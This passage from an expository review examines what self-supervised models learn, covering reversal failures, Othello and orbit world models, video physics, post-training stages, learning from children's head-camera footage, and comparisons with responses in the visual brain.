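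Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a single stored fact that the models used in both directions and did not find one. The network's representations of "A is B" and "B is A" were far apart, and a linear classifier often could not distinguish the step between them from a step to some other fact. The models seemed to have stored two separate entries, though a linear test could have missed a more complicated connection.

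A model can also learn a relation and still fail to reverse a fact. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small language models from scratch on invented families. After reading that A is the father of B, the best models could answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time, although no text about that pair had used the word "son". They had learned how "father" and "son" are related. But A comes before B in that question and its answer, as it did in training. Accuracy fell sharply when the question gave B and the answer was A.

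Zhu and colleagues found no such drop in a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens in any order. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also attributes the problem to the left-to-right objective, which reinforces only the prediction of B from A. However, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) reports that recent analyses still find reversal failures in models that read in both directions, perhaps partly because the training data describe many relations mainly in one direction.

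### Boards and planets

Many researchers hope that a model that predicts sequences well will acquire a world model, an internal account of whatever produces the sequences. The board game Othello became a standard test because the position on the board determines which moves are legal. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that nobody gave this network the rules or told it that there was a board. The 2022 paper nevertheless found a representation of the board inside the network and linked it causally to the moves the network predicted. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models and could match the models' internal representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

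A network that represents the board may not use it for anything else, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how pretrained networks learn new tasks. They gave every Othello position a random answer, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and examined its predictions for other lists of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of random answers. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should often give different answers when the positions differ.

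On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating equal positions alike, compared with 0.71 for one without pretraining. For telling different positions apart, pretraining lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.62. The pretrained network was especially likely to confuse two positions if they allowed the same legal moves. Its training had only required it to predict a legal next move, so it could ignore any other difference between boards.

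The pretrained network had still learned something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network without pretraining. Their results are compatible with the earlier finding that the board can be read from the network, but show that 100 examples were too few to make the network rely on that information.

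The same paper's experiment with planets is better known. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to other problems:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in new ones almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of variation that a model accounts for, and here it can flatter a weak model, since simply repeating a planet's last position would account for about 99.8% in one-step predictions. But the transformer was much better than that. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller.

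The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

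Lack of supervision does not fully explain this failure. The fine-tuning was supervised, with correct forces from thousands of solar systems as targets, but the network still didn't find the law. Three commercial models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also mostly did badly at a small version of the task, though their prompts did not identify the numbers as forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the network and its inputs. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates instead, and added a little noise to the inputs in training so that small errors would not build up. Then they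 varied how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | How well a linear probe reads the forces (R²) | How well it reads the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A network that is given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did. A network given only two positions cannot do that reliably and instead computes something close to Newton's force. Both learned without labels, from the same kind of data and with the same objective. The difference came from an inductive bias. The researchers limited the second network to two positions because they knew that two successive positions determine the next one in Newton's physics.

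The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing the model with the lowest error would have chosen Kepler's. These results only partly answer Vafa and colleagues, because the new simulations gave every sun the same mass, and a linear probe shows that forces can be read from the network's activations but not that the network would apply Newton's law to a new problem.

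### Videos of impossible events

Video seems a more natural source of physical knowledge than lists of coordinates. Millions of videos show a ball rolling behind a box and coming out on the other side, so nobody has to write down that the ball still exists while it is hidden. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tests what V-JEPA, a joint-embedding predictive model, learns from video. V-JEPA is trained to predict the representations of hidden regions of a video rather than their pixels.

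The test is based on a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. The model receives two similar videos, one possible and one impossible. In the impossible one, an object might vanish or change shape while out of sight. The model predicts how each video will continue, and the distance between its prediction and the representation of what follows measures its surprise. The model passes if its surprise is larger for the impossible video. Random guessing would pass half the time. The test needs no labels and no further training, so the result reflects what the model learned in pretraining.

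On three collections of such videos, V-JEPA made significantly larger prediction errors on the impossible ones. Models that predict pixels, and language models that answer questions about video, scored closer to chance at telling the two kinds apart. There are two likely reasons. Predicting raw data can use up a network's capacity on detail, as van den Oord and colleagues pointed out. Also, when a ball could reappear in several places, a network trained to minimize squared error on pixels does best by predicting a blur across all of them. A network that predicts representations can leave out what it cannot predict. But the models also differed in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what each model predicts.

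The paper presents its results as a challenge to the view that physical understanding requires built-in knowledge of objects, and V-JEPA did learn its expectations without any. But registering a vanished ball as unexpected is a limited achievement, because a rule of thumb that things don't disappear would be enough. The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without having learned a general law. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, argues that watching may not be enough.

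### What labels add after pretraining

After pretraining alone, a language model continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore add further training stages that reintroduce human judgements.

One of these is fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good replies. The loss is usually next-token prediction on the reply alone, so it is the supervised loss from the argument about GPT-2. Another stage uses preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the better one a higher score. If the scores are $r_w$ for the preferred reply and $r_l$ for the other, a common loss is

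$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

A one-point lead means the reward model gives the preferred reply a 73% chance of being better. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies that score well. When a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or programming, the result of the check can replace the reward model's score.

Training on demonstrations and preferences supplies information that is hard to get from prediction alone. Berglund and colleagues note that a model learns from pretraining what people would write, which is not always what is true. The web contains good and bad translations, and the model learns from demonstrations or preferences which of them people want.

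Researchers find it harder to establish whether the later stages also create new abilities, because developers rarely publish enough about their data. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models only on text they had written themselves. They pretrained each model on text about two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about the first group only. In the best settings, the model correctly answered more than 95% of questions about the jobs of people in the second group. It had learned these facts from unlabelled text, and fine-tuning had taught it to give them as answers. Fine-tuning could not make up for facts that the model had failed to store during pretraining. When the researchers increased the number of families far beyond what the model could memorise, accuracy fell towards zero.

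A similar division appeared with reasoning about relations. The researchers put a new fact about strangers in the prompt, such as "A is the father of B", and tested whether the model could complete "B is the son of". Models learned to do this during pretraining once the text covered more than about 2,000 families. With 10,000 families, accuracy rose from 13.5% when the text described each family in one way to 95% when it described each in ten ways. To answer the same thing as a question after fine-tuning, models needed text about more than 20,000 families. Between those two thresholds, they could complete the sentence but still couldn't answer the question after fine-tuning.

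For large commercial models, the closest evidence is a study by Calderon and colleagues. They count a fact as stored if the model can complete the original Wikipedia passage or answer a question placed directly after it. They count it as known only if the model can answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because knowledge requires four correct answers and storage requires only one success.

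Intermediate reasoning, which developers strengthen through reinforcement learning, recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had stored but could not recall directly. For facts they had not stored, the figure was at most 20%. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models access what they learned in pretraining. The comparison used the same finished model with and without reasoning, so it does not directly test the effect of the labelled stages. The results on rewards for correct answers also fit this interpretation, since pretrained models given enough attempts could already solve as many problems as models trained with those rewards.

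Later training can also add knowledge. The fictitious celebrities in the reversal experiments were new to GPT-3, and after fine-tuning it named them 96.7% of the time when the question followed the order of the training sentence. As with older facts, the model could recall the new ones in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues also cite work suggesting that new knowledge introduced after pretraining can interfere with a model's use of what it had already learned.

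## Comparison with children and brains

Whether self-supervised learning resembles how children learn depends on how much labelling children get and whether a network trained without labels learns similar things from similar experience.

### Names, falls and evolution

Hernandez-Garcia argues that the names of these methods are mostly brands, and also disputes the idea that children and animals learn without supervision. Parents point at things and name them, for example, and young zebra finches learn to sing partly from the reactions of adult females. Hernandez-Garcia also counts other things as supervision: the feedback children get from their bodies when they learn to walk, the smooth changes in what they see, and evolution, which in effect pretrains the brain.

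Of these, only naming gives a child labels. When a toddler leans too far and falls, the learning target comes from the world. The smoothness of visual input is a property of unlabelled data that self-supervised methods for video also rely on, so it strengthens the comparison with children. Evolution provides an inductive bias, but natural selection depends on whether an animal survives and reproduces, which is a different signal from the right answer for each thing it sees. The objection shows that an infant is a poor match for a network that starts from random weights, but it doesn't settle how much the names matter.

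Most of what a child sees probably comes without a name. SAYCam is a collection of videos from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) automatically measured how well the speech matched the view, and kept only 138 of 478 hours. Even in those hours, some of the speech gave instructions rather than descriptions.

A few labels can still make a large difference, as they do in semi-supervised learning. *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds picked out a newly named object more than 70% of the time. Five minutes later they did no better than chance, unless the experimenter had given them feedback while teaching the names.

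Children do not always need such teaching. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) reports that Tseltal Maya infants, whom adults seldom address, knew common nouns, as well as greetings that they could have learned only by overhearing. But overheard speech still consists of other people's words, and hearing them may not be enough. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* cites studies of hearing children with deaf parents as evidence that "mere exposure" to a language is not enough to learn it.

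### What a network learns from a child's view

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks on the SAYCam videos without the sound. Their best results came from DINO. They tested each frozen encoder on nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places or outlining objects, mostly with linear probes. The table gives average scores relative to the same method trained on all of ImageNet:

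| Training images | Relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5 |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5 |
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |

The averages are uncertain by about 6 to 8 points, so the order of the middle rows means little. The gap to ImageNet is clear, and it comes from the images rather than the labels, because every trained network in the table was self-supervised. At five frames a second, child S's video contains about 3.5 million frames, but it was only as useful as 128,000 ImageNet photographs. Successive video frames are nearly identical, whereas a photographer has usually pointed the camera at something. The encoders trained on children's videos also relied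 more on the background to recognise objects.

Orhan and Lake conclude that a network can learn broad categories without built-in knowledge of objects, though they leave open whether it could reach a human level. The videos used to train the network amount to about 40 days of waking experience, so a child has far more data. But the network benefits from choices the child has already made about where to go and what to look at.

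### Pairing the view with speech

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, added the words. They used 61 hours of child S's recordings, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and trained a model called CVCL to match frames with what somebody was saying at the time. The loss was contrastive, with speech in place of a second version of the picture. In the test, the model received a word and had to choose the matching picture from four:

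| Model | Scenes from the child's life, 22 words | Objects on white backgrounds, 64 words |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL with speech and frames shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL with a random, frozen image encoder | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Linear probe trained with labels | 81.6% | 90.7% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In familiar surroundings, CVCL came within about 5 points of CLIP, which had trained on 400 million captioned images. On isolated objects, CVCL did much worse than CLIP, and it chose correctly more than half the time for only 16 of the 64 words. Some of its mistakes came from the child's routine. People mostly talked about hands when the child was playing in sand, so the model connected "hand" with sand.

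Vong and colleagues call this training self-supervised because it uses nothing from outside the recordings. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) calls such pairs "weakly supervised", which seems fairer. A parent who says "there's the bucket" supplies a name, although nothing marks which part of the scene it belongs to. Shuffling the speech removed nearly all of the learning, so the model depended on people talking about what was in view. Vong and colleagues estimate that one labelled picture was at least as useful as seven examples from natural speech.

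The model also trained on the same shuffled recordings many times, while a child lives through each day once and in order. Results from a newer model suggest this difference need not matter much, at least for vision.

### A smaller gap with a different method

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, point out another problem with the earlier tests. A linear probe is trained on labelled examples for each new visual task, but children don't receive such sets of examples. The paper's model, BabyZWM, doesn't need them either. It receives one video frame and a random tenth of the patches from a frame less than half a second later, and learns to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the patches from the later frame mainly have to show how those things moved.

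A program finds an object with the trained model by shifting one patch of the object in the input and checking what else moves in the prediction. The parts that move together probably belong to the same object. Similar manipulations provide estimates of motion and depth.

Aw and colleagues trained BabyZWM on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 young children, or roughly three months of waking life. The model outlined objects about as well as some networks trained on outlines drawn by people, though slightly less well than the best one. Given two views of a scene, like those from a pair of eyes, it correctly judged which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time. It performed similarly on most tasks when trained on only 132 hours of video from one child. This was also true when it went through that child's video once in order of age, with clips shuffled only within periods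 of up to a day.

The gap between children's video and curated images depends on the method as well as the data. V-JEPA 2 did almost perfectly on most parts of a short test of physical reasoning after its usual training, but not after training on the children's videos. BabyZWM did well after training on those videos. However, it does not learn the names of anything, and part of its ability comes from programs the researchers wrote to extract objects and depth from its predictions. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain, which gives some support to Hernandez-Garcia's argument about an evolved starting point.

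### Predicting responses in the visual brain

The ventral visual stream is the series of brain areas that people and other primates use to recognise objects. For years, networks trained on labels gave the best predictions of its activity, even though infants do not receive a million labelled photographs. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2020) found in *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* that contrastive networks matched or outperformed the best supervised networks at predicting responses in several of these areas. Adding a small number of labels made the networks' mistakes more like people's.

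Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, made a more controlled comparison, using the same architecture and photographs with and without labels. They scanned people who were looking at pictures and, for each small volume of brain tissue, fitted a weighted sum of the network's outputs to the measured response. Then they checked whether the predicted responses made the same pictures similar as the real ones did. One set of pictures showed eight items, each turned to five angles, and the other showed 72 everyday objects. The table gives the share of explainable variation that each kind of network captured:

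| Brain area | Turned items, no labels | Turned items, labels | Everyday objects, no labels | Everyday objects, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas | 88% | 82% | 74% | 65% |
| Rear object areas | 84% | 91% | 47% | 41% |
| Front object areas | 94% | 87% | 32% | 28% |

After correction for the number of comparisons, the supervised networks never predicted the brain significantly better than the self-supervised ones, although they classified photographs much more accurately (59% against 37% on ImageNet, by one measure). More accurate contrastive networks, including SimCLR, did not predict the brain better either. For everyday objects, both kinds of network failed to explain most of the variation in the front areas, so their equal scores there partly reflect that both predicted poorly.

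Some brain regions respond mainly to faces or to places, which some theories explain by a built-in need to recognise those categories. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found units in self-supervised networks that were selective for faces or scenes. These units reproduced most of the known response patterns of the corresponding brain regions. A network can therefore develop this selectivity without labels, although its training photographs still have to contain faces or scenes.

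### Human categories and human mistakes

In *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) compared networks with human judgements instead of brain scans. They trained one small network with SimCLR and another with labels, using the same augmentations and 50 categories of CIFAR-100. Then they gave each network ten examples of each of the other 50 categories and tested how well it could tell pairs of those categories apart. The best layers of both networks were about 90% accurate.

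Kataoka and colleagues used each network's errors to sort the 50 new categories into ten groups, since categories that a network often confused presumably have similar representations. The groups from both networks matched broader human-defined classes, such as large carnivores, about equally well. They also compared the networks' errors on CIFAR-10 with those of 2,750 people. The rank correlation was between 0.8 and 0.9 throughout the contrastive network, and the supervised network reached similar values in its later layers.

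These results fit the earlier finding that supervised and contrastive networks tend to fail on the same images. They are weaker evidence about whether the networks learn meaning, because leopards and tigers look alike as well as belonging to the same broad class. A network that had learned only about appearance would group them together too. A better test would use things that look different but belong together, such as a candle and a light bulb.

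### Why equal prediction cannot settle the question

If two networks predict the brain equally well, the scores give no reason to prefer one training method over the other. The way researchers fit a network to a brain makes ties more likely. Suppose one network has a unit a for how animal-like a picture is and a unit b for how large the object is, while another network has units for a + b and a − b. A part of the brain that responds only to animals has the response

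$$r = a = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

so a weighted sum fits it perfectly from either network. More generally, any reversible linear mixing of a representation can be undone by the fitted weights. Konkle and Alvarez suspect that their own procedure may be too flexible, because it greatly improved the scores of untrained networks, which rivalled trained ones in the early visual areas. Without the fitting step, the supervised network was the better match in one case, the front object areas' responses to turned items.

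In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) found the same problem on a larger scale. Many of the 224 models they examined predicted the brain about equally well despite clear differences in their representations. Conwell and colleagues also suggest that the standard methods are too flexible.

The ties may also arise because different methods learn the same dimensions. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the dimensions shared by networks with different architectures, tasks and training data are the ones that best match the human brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. If nearly every method that learns from natural images arrives at the same few dimensions, researchers cannot use their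 presence in a brain to tell which method produced them.

Even a network that predicted brain responses perfectly would match only the result of learning. The people scanned had spent years hearing the names of things, and their brains could have reached the same state through names, observation, evolution or some combination. Konkle and Alvarez therefore present their networks as proof that brain-like representations can be learned without category labels, not as models of how the brain learns. That proof is enough to refute the claim that such representations require labels.

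Evidence about the learning process has to come from observing a brain as it changes. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (Jia, Hong and DiCarlo, 2021) linked changes in people's object recognition that arose without labels to changes in neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the ventral stream. The study investigated continuity over time as the learning signal. The eyes usually see the same object from one moment to the next, so the brain could learn to treat successive views alike, much as a contrastive network does with two crops of a photograph.
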